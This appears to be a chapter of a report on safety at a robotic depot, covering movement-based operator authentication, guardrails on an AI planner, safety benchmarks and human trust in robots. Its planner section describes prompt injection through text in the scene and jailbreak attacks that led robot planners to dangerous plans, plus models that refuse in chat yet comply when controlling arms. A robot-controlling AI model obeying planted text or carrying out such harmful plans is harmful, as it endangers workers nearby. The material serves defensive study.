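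Almohamade tested this with 30 students and staff at Sheffield, who each guided a KUKA robot arm through a flat maze 15 times. The arm's own sensors measured force and twist ten times a second, so the method needed no extra equipment. Almohamade used these measurements to calculate features such as the average force and how much it varied. A machine-learning model learned each person's style from their first nine runs and was then tested on identifying them from the other six.

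With one check at the end of each run, the model accepted the right person 96.11% of the time, so the false rejection rate was about 3.9%. The false acceptance rate was 0.13%. Both rates come from the same few mistakes, and the percentages match the model attributing seven of the 180 test runs to the wrong person. Those seven are 3.9% of the runs but only 0.13% of the 5,220 comparisons with wrong people, since the model compared each run with 29 of them. The false acceptance rate is the average chance that one participant's run passes as that of another particular participant.

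When Almohamade checked the operator's identity three times during each run, false rejections rose to about 12.6% and false acceptances to 0.43%, probably because each check was based on less movement.

Almohamade gave each user a trust score, starting at the maximum of 100, to avoid locking people out over every doubtful result. In the version with one check per run, a good match added 7.5 points, up to the maximum. A doubtful match took away 7.5, and a poor one took away 30. The system locked out anyone whose score fell below 80, so one poor match or three doubtful ones in a row were enough.

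| Checks | Impostors' progress before lockout | Genuine users' progress before lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One per run | 1 of 6 runs | 5.23 of 6 runs |
| Three per run | 2 of 18 segments | 12.17 of 18 segments |

More frequent checks stopped impostors after two-thirds of a run instead of a full run, but they also locked out genuine users earlier, after an average of 68% of their work instead of 87%.

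These results show that people handle a robot arm differently enough for a model to tell them apart in a laboratory. Telling them apart in a workplace would be harder. Everyone in the experiment did the same maze, and the model already had a profile for each impostor, so the test doesn't show how well it would detect a stranger. The impostors also weren't trying to imitate anyone. This is a common gap, since only eight of the 28 earlier continuous authentication systems that Almohamade reviewed had been tested against deliberate attacks.

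At the depot, the method could work when a technician guides an arm by hand, but not when the fleet server is running the robot and nobody is touching it. Almohamade also tested a glove with built-in sensors on tasks such as inserting screws. This glove might suit a site where workers can't use fingerprint readers because they wear ordinary gloves.

### What 2,880 checks do to a shift

Even a small error rate adds up when a system checks constantly. Suppose the depot checks each operator every 10 seconds, or 2,880 times in an eight-hour shift. If 0.1% of the checks wrongly reject the operator, each operator is wrongly locked out about three times per shift, which adds up to about 52 lockouts a day across 18 operator shifts. At the 3.9% rate from the maze experiment, each operator would be locked out about 112 times per shift, although a maze run is not the same as 10 seconds of ordinary work.

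The depot could wait for three failures in a row before it locks anyone out. If the errors were independent, the chance that any given three checks all fail would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. With 2,878 sets of three consecutive checks in a shift, the depot would wrongly lock someone out about once every 53 years.

Requiring three failures instead of one slows detection. If each check has a 90% chance of catching an impostor, detection takes an average of 1.1 checks under a single-failure rule and 3.7 under a three-failure rule. That gives the impostor about 26 more seconds, long enough to drive a robot 39 metres at 1.5 metres a second.

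The 53-year figure is also far too optimistic, because the errors are not independent. If an operator fails a check because of a sore wrist or new gloves, the cause will still be there at the next check 10 seconds later. If the overall error rate stays at 0.1% but each failure has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the 2.88 failures per shift come in about 1.44 groups, and a quarter of those groups contain at least three failures. Each operator is then wrongly locked out about once every three shifts, and the depot has six or seven wrongful lockouts a day. An operator with a lasting injury could easily account for most of them.

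Asking for a different kind of proof works better than repeating a check that keeps failing for the same reason. After one failure, the depot's console slows the robot and asks the operator to tap their badge. If the operator taps within 15 seconds, work continues. If not, the robot finishes its current movement, sets down any load and waits for a new login. With three false alarms per shift and two seconds per tap, each operator loses about six seconds per shift. A badge tap won't expose an impostor who has also stolen the badge, so the console asks for a PIN if the checks keep failing. The depot uses the checks only to protect control sessions, since a record of how someone moves all day could also reveal an injury or how fast they work.

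## Limiting what an AI planner can make a robot do

A command can be harmful even if the depot knows who is commanding each robot. The AI planner has its own certificate, gets a token for each order and sends its plans in the right format, so when it misinterprets an order, the fleet server receives a bad plan from an authenticated sender.

### How a valid command becomes a harmful one

The planner can misread an order, as it did when it parked a robot across the fire exit. It can also misread the scene, for instance by mistaking a glass jar for a plastic one and making the robot grip it too hard.

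Text in the scene can also mislead a planner built on a vision-language model, because the model takes in the written order and the camera image together and cannot reliably tell authorized instructions from other text in view. If a stocktaker left a sheet on rack C14 last week that reads "all stock to bench 5", the planner could treat it as part of today's order. Someone could also leave misleading text there deliberately, without access to the network.

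*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have got language-model planners to make robots, even commercial ones, behave dangerously.

A narrow token from the clerk would stop the robot from taking the boxes to bench 5. But the token would not block a sheet that changed only how the robot stacked them, because the destination would still be right.

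### What each layer can catch

The usual approach is to put several checks between the planner and the motors. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised workplaces and calls for layers ranging from quick collision avoidance to looking ahead over a whole task. At the depot, the planner proposes a plan, a rule checker on the fleet server tests it against the site's rules, and the safety controller enforces the physical limits. A motion filter can add another check just above the safety controller.

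| Layer | What it examines | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI planner | The order and the camera images | A request that is plainly dangerous | Its own misreadings |
| Rule checker | The steps of the plan | A stop in front of the fire exit | Hazards that no rule covers, and objects missing from the map |
| Motion filter | Each movement, many times a second | An arm closing on a packer too fast | A slow movement with a dangerous object |
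| Safety controller | Speed, force and distance | Any breach of those limits, whatever caused it | A wrong destination or a wrong load |

A rule checker needs a plan made of named steps, such as "drive to C14" or "grip box". If a single model turns images directly into joint speeds, there are no such steps to check, so only the bottom two layers remain.

### Testing a plan against the site's rules

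The simplest checker applies fixed rules. To check the rule "no robot may stop within two metres of the north door", it looks up each planned stop on a map and measures its distance from the door. It always gives the same result for the same plan, so the depot can test it thoroughly. Other rules concern the order of events, such as setting down a load before entering the charging bay. Engineers often write these in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always, never or eventually happen.

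Someone has to think of each rule in advance, though. If contractors close the north door for a week and open a temporary exit beside bench 3, the fixed rule protects the wrong door.

RoboGuard, the system that Ravichandran and colleagues built, is meant to adapt rules like this to the robot's surroundings. It works in two stages:

1. A separate language model reads a few general rules, a description of the robot, and a map of the objects, people and places the robot has detected. It reasons through each rule in turn and writes specific ones in temporal logic, such as "never go to region 4" if there is a person in region 4. It never sees the user's instructions, so a malicious instruction can't influence it directly.
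2. An ordinary program reads the planner's steps one at a time and checks whether the sequence satisfies those rules. If it does, the robot carries out the plan. If it doesn't, the program substitutes a safe one.

The researchers gave RoboGuard three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. They tried to get a robot's planner to carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They tested each method in 210 trials, using ten wordings for each behaviour in three kinds of simulated environment.

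| Method | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Strongest attack prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack adapted to RoboGuard from outside | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| Attack adapted with a view of its internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try repeatedly. If each attack had an independent 2.5% chance of success, 28 attacks would have about an even chance of producing at least one harmful plan. The depot should therefore alert a supervisor after the first few refusals instead of only logging them.

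On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests and allowed all ten safe tasks. But even if the trials were independent, 35 successes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. Ten safe tasks are even weaker evidence of how often RoboGuard would refuse legitimate work. At the depot, wrongly refusing 1% of tasks would hold up 40 tasks a day.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the second stage always returns a plan that obeys the generated rules. The proof doesn't cover whether those rules are right, and the failures in the tests came from missing or unsuitable rules. In some trials, the first stage had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

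RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, so it cannot protect a person the cameras miss. On the real robot, it allowed a search for a person to begin because the map was still empty, then blocked the robot from approaching once the person appeared on the map.

Text in the scene might also reach RoboGuard through the map. If the mapping software copied the words on the stocktaker's sheet into an object's label, the shielded model would read them. The depot can reduce this risk by allowing only labels from a fixed list, such as "box", "person" and "sign".

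### Filtering each movement

A plan can follow every rule and still bring a robot's arm too close to someone who steps forward. A safety filter checks movements as they happen and changes an unsafe command only as much as needed to make it safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, whose value is zero or higher as long as the robot is in a safe state.

For a robot near a person, a simple version is:

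h = distance to the person − minimum distance

The filter lets h fall no faster than a set rate, written γ, multiplied by h. In symbols, dh/dt ≥ −γh. If the person is 1.5 metres away, the minimum is 0.5 metres and the rate is 1 per second, then h is 1.0 metre and the gap may close at up to 1.0 metre a second. The limit tightens as the robot gets closer:

| Distance | h | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|---|
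| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The robot slows smoothly, whereas a simple stop line would let it travel at full speed until the last moment. A higher rate lets it approach faster and brake later.

Closing speed includes the person's movement. If someone 1.5 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres a second to meet the limit, which it may not be able to do if there is a rack behind it.

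The simple version can also require more braking than the robot has. When the person is standing still, the deceleration needed to follow the limit is the rate multiplied by the robot's speed. The depot's robots brake at 1 metre per second squared, so with a rate of 1 per second they can follow the limit only from a closing speed of 1.0 metre a second or less, which is below their normal speed of 1.5. With a rate of 2 per second, the filter would allow 2.0 metres a second at the same 1.5-metre distance, and following the limit from that speed would take four times the braking they have.

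Parma and colleagues build the separation rules of ISO 10218 into their filter and deal with this by changing h. They set h to the closest distance they predict between the person and the robot during a worst-case stop, minus the minimum gap. The prediction accounts for the robot's reaction time and braking and the person's acceleration. The filter therefore starts slowing the arm while it still has room to stop.

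They tried the filter in two controllers. The first lets the arm move freely around the person. The second slows the arm along its planned path and keeps it within a set margin of that path.

| Simulated controller | Laps in 15,000 seconds | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speed filter | 41 | 100% |
| New filter, free movement | 994 | 63% |
| New filter, movement near the path | 789 | 93% |

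The second controller would suit a packing bench better, because an arm that misses more than a third of its planned points would not get much packing done.

In tests on a real arm, h sometimes fell below zero when a person moved quickly towards the arm while it was still moving towards them. The arm was braking or trying to move aside, but it couldn't reverse instantly. Parma and colleagues say their framework mathematically guarantees safety, but the guarantee holds only if the prediction is accurate and the motors can produce a safe movement. They suggest a larger minimum gap to allow for errors.

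In 0.0004% of cycles, the software also failed to calculate a movement in time, so it repeated its previous command. At 500 cycles a second, this would happen about 173 times a day in an arm running around the clock. A single lapse lasts two thousandths of a second and hardly matters, but the safety controller still has to catch a long run of them.

### Recognising danger and acting on it

A filter like this has no information about what the gripper is holding, so only the planner or the rule checker can prevent the robot from slowly handing someone an open blade. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test AI models' judgement about such dangers.

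The latest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 alongside a new set of robot models. The model being tested directs a second model that moves the robot. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the tested model must enforce safety limits, watch the surroundings, judge whether a task is physically possible, and ask a person when something is unclear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) adds that the test measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions. Neither announcement gives a score for it.

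The previous version, ASIMOV-2.0, does have published results. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, drew on US hospital injury reports to create 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. They also made 164 images, each with a physical limit such as a maximum weight per arm, and asked models to point out the objects the robot could handle. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

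| Task | Result for models of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| Judge how a proposed action affects the risk | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Limits broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

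The models did well at naming a danger described in text but much worse at judging what to do about it or applying a particular robot's limits. They were also less accurate on video than on text, by 27% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment to prevent an injury with an average error of 0.75 seconds, but one of the depot's robots travels 1.1 metres in that time.

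Newer models have since replaced all of these. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people, and that it halts a humanoid when someone comes near. These results come from Google's own tests of its product. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* notes that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, so a buyer who relied on the model to stop the robot would be breaking the developer's terms.

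Other tests measure more directly what models do when they control a machine. *Inspect Robots* (2026) put six recent models in charge of a pair of robot arms and gave each model four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. Four of the six, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. "Most" could mean as few as 11 out of 20, which would be a poor record for a workplace. A guard kept the arms within their operating limits, but an arm can damage a human-shaped object while staying within those limits.

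*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model's refusals in conversation do not carry over when it controls a robot. The *Inspect Robots* results suggest that some do, though far from reliably. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in a 2025 benchmark, where even models that were good at perceiving hazards refused almost none of the dangerous instructions. Most of these benchmarks use simulated homes, so the exact rates won't apply to a warehouse.

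Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that tests built around yes-or-no judgements don't adequately show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Their benchmark includes 540 tasks that test safety over a longer sequence of events. *ARC* (2026) points out that even ASIMOV-Agentic tests only the model. It doesn't certify the whole system or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site, so the depot would still need to address both even if the model scored well.

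### How few industrial requirements the models meet

A workplace needs more from a model than safe judgement. The 149 industrial criteria that Kube and colleagues used also cover response speed, perception, interaction with people and the cost of fitting a model into existing equipment. Even the best models met only a fraction of these criteria.

The rating method was deliberately conservative, so some models may be better than their ratings. But the models' narrow strengths matter more to a buyer than a low total score. Handling unfamiliar objects well doesn't make up for responding too slowly near people. The depot would also struggle to combine two models with different strengths, since each may expect different sensors and produce different commands.

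The survey focuses on models that produce low-level movements, which are the hardest for a rule checker to interpret. Kube and colleagues conclude that progress depends more on building safety and the other requirements into auditable systems than on isolated benchmark successes.

### Safety inside the model or outside it

Developers who favour training safety into the model rightly argue that nobody can write a rule for every hazard. A fixed checker won't stop a robot from handing a hot drink to a child unless someone has anticipated that danger. A trained model can recognise the danger from the situation, and the training can require little extra data. Jindal and colleagues gave a robot model 200 extra examples that showed it how to check each object against a physical limit, then penalised it for breaking limits. The model then broke fewer limits than any other major model they compared,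 with no significant loss of accuracy in pointing.

Written rules can also guide the model itself. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) gave models "constitutions", sets of behavioural rules in ordinary language. They argue that people can read and change such rules much more easily than habits learned in training. But nothing outside the model enforced the rules, and even the best result matched the desired judgements only 84.3% of the time on the first ASIMOV benchmark.

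Outside limits are useful because they still apply when the model's own training fails to stop a harmful request. In the RoboGuard study, the planner's training stopped nearly 99% of plainly worded harmful requests but only about 8% of the strongest prepared attacks. Outside limits also stay the same when the vendor replaces the model, and the depot can test them without predicting everything the model might do. Their main weakness is that they cover only hazards that someone can define and sensors can detect.

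The choice therefore depends largely on the hazard. Speed, force and distance are measurable, so the safety controller should enforce limits on them whatever the model does. The site's operators can write fixed rules for known places and loads. For a hazard that depends on context, such as a hammer in the hands of someone who should not have it, a model's judgement may be the only automatic protection.

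Combining the two works best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the depot's planner produces a harmful plan once in 10,000 tasks, or every two and a half days. A rule checker that misses 5% of those plans lets one through every 50 days. If the checker uses the same model as the planner, it may fail in the same situations and miss half of the harmful plans, letting one through every five days. RoboGuard's planner and checker both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the study doesn't show how much using a different model for the checker would help.

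The depot checks plans with fixed rules wherever it can and uses a different model from the planner's for the rest. A person reviews any plan that these checks can't settle. Having a fixed program handle routine orders would also help, but it would probably reduce harmful plans by less than it reduces the planner's workload, because the planner would still handle the unusual orders, which it is most likely to misread.

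## Matching people's trust to the robot's reliability

When the depot's automatic checks can't determine whether a plan is safe, a person reviews it. The review helps only if that person doubts the planner when it is likely to be wrong. Approving every plan delays the work without making it safer, and a reviewer who rejects them all loses the benefit of using robots. The packers make a similar judgement when they decide whether to look up as a robot passes.

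### What calibrated trust means

Much of the research on matching trust to reliability builds on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behaviour that may follow. The two can differ, as when an operator distrusts a robot but uses it anyway because there is no time to do the job by hand.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* explains that automation bias is a kind of misuse in which people defer to a system even when they have evidence that it is wrong. Too little trust leads to disuse, in which people reject a machine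 that would have helped them.

Even when people's trust is well calibrated on average, it should also reflect differences in reliability between robots. If an operator watches two robots equally closely although one fails a hundred times as often, the operator's trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution. Trust can also be more or less specific. With high functional specificity, a person might trust the robot to drive to a rack but not to tell glass from plastic. With high temporal specificity, their trust changes when the robot or its surroundings change.

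Lee and See also list three things people base their trust on: the machine's performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose it was designed for. Trust based on only one of them tends to be fragile. A storekeeper who knows only that the robots have never hit anyone has no reason to slow down at the blind corner, but she does if she also knows that the scanners can't detect anything behind the racks.

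### What drives trust, and what one failure does to it

Hancock and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis of studies of trust in robots sorts the influences on trust into those that come from the robot, the person and the surroundings. It found that the robot's own characteristics, particularly its performance, mattered most. For a buyer, that suggests spending money on reliability before a friendlier appearance, though knowing what raises trust doesn't show whether people's trust is deserved.

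Neither approach gives a number for how far one failure should change someone's mind. For that, researchers use models that update an estimate after every task. A simple one, based on the beta distribution, starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so trust begins at 50%:

trust = (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

After 48 successes and no failures, trust is 49 ÷ 50, or 98%. One failure lowers it to 49 ÷ 51, or 96%.

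People often react more strongly. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) note that even one mistake could cause a large loss of trust in their past experiments. The model can represent this by counting each failure as ten, a weight chosen here for illustration. Trust then falls to 49 ÷ 60, or 82%, and the robot needs another 490 successes to get back to 98%, compared with 49 under equal weights. One of the depot's robots would take about two and a half days to complete the 490 successes.

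The equal-weight version is a reasonable estimate of the robot's reliability, and the weighted version describes a person who reacts strongly to failures. The difference between them measures miscalibration. Both versions are flawed because they count every task alike, even though fetching 48 boxes provides very little evidence about what the robot will do when someone steps out in front of it.

### The fire evacuation

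*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot in what looked like a real fire. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led them to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot and, for some volunteers, made it enter the wrong room and circle twice before it reached the conference room.

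The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The robot pointed away from the door they had come in by, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. With a group that small, however, the result is still consistent with a true refusal rate of about one in five.

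The researchers tested worse failures on a few more people. Five who had seen the robot break down also followed it, according to Computerworld. When it pointed to a dark room full of furniture, two people obeyed and two others stayed beside it instead of leaving. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that errors during the emergency itself were the only thing the team found that discouraged people from following the robot.

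The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure to people under time pressure. They also suggest that the volunteers may have sensed they weren't in danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. If so, the volunteers' behavior was partly a response to being in an experiment.

Later results vary widely. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation with remote participants. Some saw a robot that led the way to an exit, and others saw a series of robots that only pointed.

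| What the participant had seen | Followed a leading robot | Followed pointing robots |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | Under 12% | 3% |

The 2016 robot also pointed, and everyone followed it. One possible reason for the difference is that real smoke makes people feel at risk. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger may increase overtrust, and notes that people had refused to follow a faulty robot in the same team's earlier virtual studies. But Wagner says his laboratory had mixed results when it tried to confirm its simulations physically, and he cites another group's physical test in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) also describes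 a physical evacuation, but it used 14 people to model how evacuees move, so it wasn't a repeat of the 2016 test.

So 100% is a poor estimate of how many people would follow a faulty robot in a fire. But the experiment does show that people may still follow a robot after seeing it fail. At the depot, the fire drill should teach staff to follow the exit signs whatever the robots are doing, and the robots shouldn't display anything that looks like directions.

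### The robot at the dormitory door

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested people's trust in a robot outside an emergency. They put a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard student residences, where a hidden operator had it ask passers-by to let it through. In one version, it carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company. The study covered 108 people in 72 trials.

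| Robot and request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The disguise raised the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%. Groups let the undisguised robot in much more often than individuals did, perhaps because each member felt reassured by the others. People were not significantly more or less likely to help if they thought someone was steering the robot.

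In 15 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. The researchers call this a trend because the difference from other trials wasn't statistically significant. Some participants raised the idea only when the researchers asked about their concerns in the interview afterwards, so they may not have been worried at the time.

The researchers counted every successful entry as overtrust, which seems a little strict, since a student who saw the box of cookies could reasonably assume that somebody had ordered it. They also didn't send a human stranger to the same doors, so the study can't show that people trust robots more than they trust each other. In a US government test at airports in 1999, undercover agents got into restricted areas behind employees in 71 of 75 attempts, a higher rate than the robot achieved with or without its disguise.

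Even so, the result counts against relying on reminders. The doors had signs against letting strangers in, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email about thieves doing exactly this. One group asked the robot whether it had an access card. It only repeated its request, and they let it in.

The depot can have its doors check each robot's certificate so that staff don't have to decide whether to let it through. Anyone who finds a robot waiting at a closed door then knows to call a supervisor instead of holding the door open.

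### How far this carries over to trained staff

A similar test took place at a workplace in Ghent, Belgium. The robot stood by a badge-controlled door in a building that included offices and a research institute, where staff had strict instructions to let nobody into the secure area. Kaspersky, the security company that helped run the test, reports in *Social exposure* that 40% unlocked the door and held it open. Staff also readily accepted the robot when it carried a pizza box, although Kaspersky gives no rate for that version. Instructions alone didn't solve the problem, but the robot was a novelty to these workers, and people who see 20 robots a day might behave differently.

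Experience with automation might not make people more careful with it. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. The pilots' trust may still have been well calibrated if the automation in the study was reliable.

The depot also should not try to hire natural sceptics. In another study that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a test of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

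High stakes don't reliably make people careful either. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. By contrast, in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, no participant reported blindly following a robot adviser. One showed functional specificity, calling the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". But participants were describing their own reasoning, and people can defer to a machine without noticing or admitting it.

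Language models may make it harder to match people's trust to a robot's reliability because they can sound equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of research on robots with language models, reports that the models often increase overtrust, and that invented facts and inconsistent reasoning contribute to poor calibration. It also warns that short deployments miss how trust changes over time. Excessive reliance is also harder to measure with these models because an answer can be partly right, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. For example, a plan might specify the correct rack but have the robot stack the boxes dangerously.

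Together, these studies are good evidence that ordinary people and working adults can trust a robot too much, but weak evidence of how often the depot's staff would do so. The depot would have to measure that itself, for instance by occasionally planting a bad plan in the review queue and recording whether the reviewer notices.

### When people trust too little

The robot experiments above mostly tested for excessive trust, so they can't show how often staff reject a robot that works. Lee and See cite older industrial research in which paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. In the same body of field research, operators who had already worked with computers were more willing to accept the new systems.

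At the depot, disuse of the robots might look like diligence. Suppose the operators don't trust the robots with heavy boxes and do 5% of all tasks themselves. That is 200 tasks a day, as many as one robot completes, so the depot has in effect bought a twentieth of its fleet without using it. If each task takes three minutes by hand, the operators also spend ten hours a day on this work.

Overriding the robot can also make the work less safe. If the robots drop a heavy box once in 10,000 tasks and tired people drop one once in 1,000, those 200 takeovers raise the expected number of drops from one every 50 days to one every five. These rates are invented, and people will do better than the robots at some tasks. The depot should compare the robots' actual drop rate with people's before it tells anyone to trust the robots more, because the operators may have noticed a fault that the records don't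 show.

### What helps people judge a robot

Practice with feedback is the best-supported way to match people's trust to a robot's reliability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance on a language model to how reliable it was. They needed the feedback because they relied on the model heavily from the start, at a rate of 83% on the first trial of one experiment. The adjustment was incomplete, since reliance fell to about the level of chance only when people were already very confident in their own answer and had also learned that the model was consistently unhelpful. The study tested assistants on a screen, so the effect may be weaker for someone who has to avoid moving robots in an aisle.

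Practice should therefore include failures similar to the ones that matter. People who had seen the evacuation robot get lost still followed it through smoke, but errors during the emergency discouraged some of them. A depot reviewer who has practised only on wrong rack numbers may not spot a blocked exit. Trainers could give each reviewer 100 plans, ten of them bad, including one with a blocked exit and one with a dangerous load, and show the right answer after each plan. They should also tell the reviewer that bad plans are much rarer in real work, or the practice may teach distrust.

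A confidence display can improve resolution by showing people which plans to check more closely, but only if its numbers are accurate. If the planner labels 400 plans as 95% certain, about 20 should turn out wrong. If 60 do, the label makes people trust the planner more than they should. The depot can check this against its own records before showing anyone the numbers. A display that never drops below 95% also doesn't help people choose which plans to check, even if it is correct on average.

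A robot's explanations do less than one might expect to match people's trust to its reliability. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined what people do when a home healthcare robot contradicts a person's memory. People tended to side with the robot and assume that the person had forgotten something, whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. An explanation can help if the reader can check it. "I chose bench 3 because the order names bench 3" takes a second to verify, but a fluent account of why a grip is safe may only persuade people to trust an unsafe one.

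After an error, a robot can try to repair people's trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested apologies, promises to do better and extra reasons for trust in a simulated office evacuation. All three could work if the robot used them when it next asked for trust, but they failed when it used them straight after the mistake. Because a well-timed apology can restore trust without making the robot any more reliable, the depot should fix the fault first. When the robot returns, the depot should tell people what went wrong, what changed and which tasks the robot has repeated successfully, so that they have evidence for trusting it again.

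### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the vendor shows the depot 300 test tasks without a failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the test rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. At a 1% failure rate, 4,000 tasks a day would mean about 40 failures a day.

A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of failure-free trials. Turned around, it gives the number of trials needed for a given claim:

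| Claim for the whole depot | Failure-free tasks needed | Time for the full fleet |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40 failures a day | 300 | Under two hours |
| At most one a day | 12,000 | 3 days |
| At most one every 30 days | 360,000 | 90 days |
| At most one a year | 4.4 million | 3 years |

One failure in 300 tasks weakens the claim considerably, because that result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 1.6%, or about 63 failures a day. A vendor who fixes the fault and then leaves the failed run out of the count claims more than the test supports.

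The depot can spend three days testing for dropped labels and similar nuisances, but it can't wait three years to learn whether the robots will injure someone. For rare and serious harm, it has to rely mainly on the safety controller and other measures it can test directly, and treat a clean operating record as supporting evidence.

The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Three hundred trips down one well-lit aisle could all succeed for the same reason. If the test has the same mix as the depot's orders, nine routine ones for every unusual one, only 30 of the 300 tasks are unusual, and 30 successes can't rule out a 9.5% failure rate on unusual orders. With 400 unusual orders a day, that could mean 38 daily failures on those orders alone. The depot should test unusual orders separately and in larger numbers than their share of the work.

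Personal experience has the same limit. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, an operator who handles 222 tasks a shift will see one about every 45 shifts, while the depot as a whole gets one every two and a half days. An operator who has worked beside the robots for two months may truthfully report no problems and still trust them too much. Posting the whole fleet's failures and near misses, sorted by task, gives each operator far more evidence than they could collect alone.

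### After an update or a new task

These counts describe the robot as it was when it did the tasks. A new version of the AI planner may choose different routes, grip boxes differently or misread orders that the old one understood. It may also be better, but people can't tell either way from the old record.

Evidence from before an update usually keeps some value, since the wheels and brakes haven't changed. One way to represent this is to count each past task as a fraction of a task. Suppose the depot has 12,000 failure-free tasks, enough to support a claim of at most one failure a day. If it counts each as a tenth of a task after an update, it has the equivalent of 1,200 tasks, which support a claim of at most ten failures a day. Choosing the fraction takes judgement. The depot might keep nearly all the evidence after correcting a spelling on the screen, but start again from zero if a new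 model plans the grips.

To make the earlier claim again, the depot needs 10,800 new tasks without a failure. The whole fleet would finish them in under three days, but a bad update would then affect all 20 robots at once. Two robots would take 27 days and put fewer people at risk. The depot can shorten the testing by first rerunning the tasks that caused trouble before, because those are the most likely to expose a new fault.

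A new task has the same effect even if the software doesn't change. A robot that has moved cardboard boxes for a year without a mistake has almost no record with glass jars, and its record in an empty aisle doesn't transfer well to one where contractors are working.

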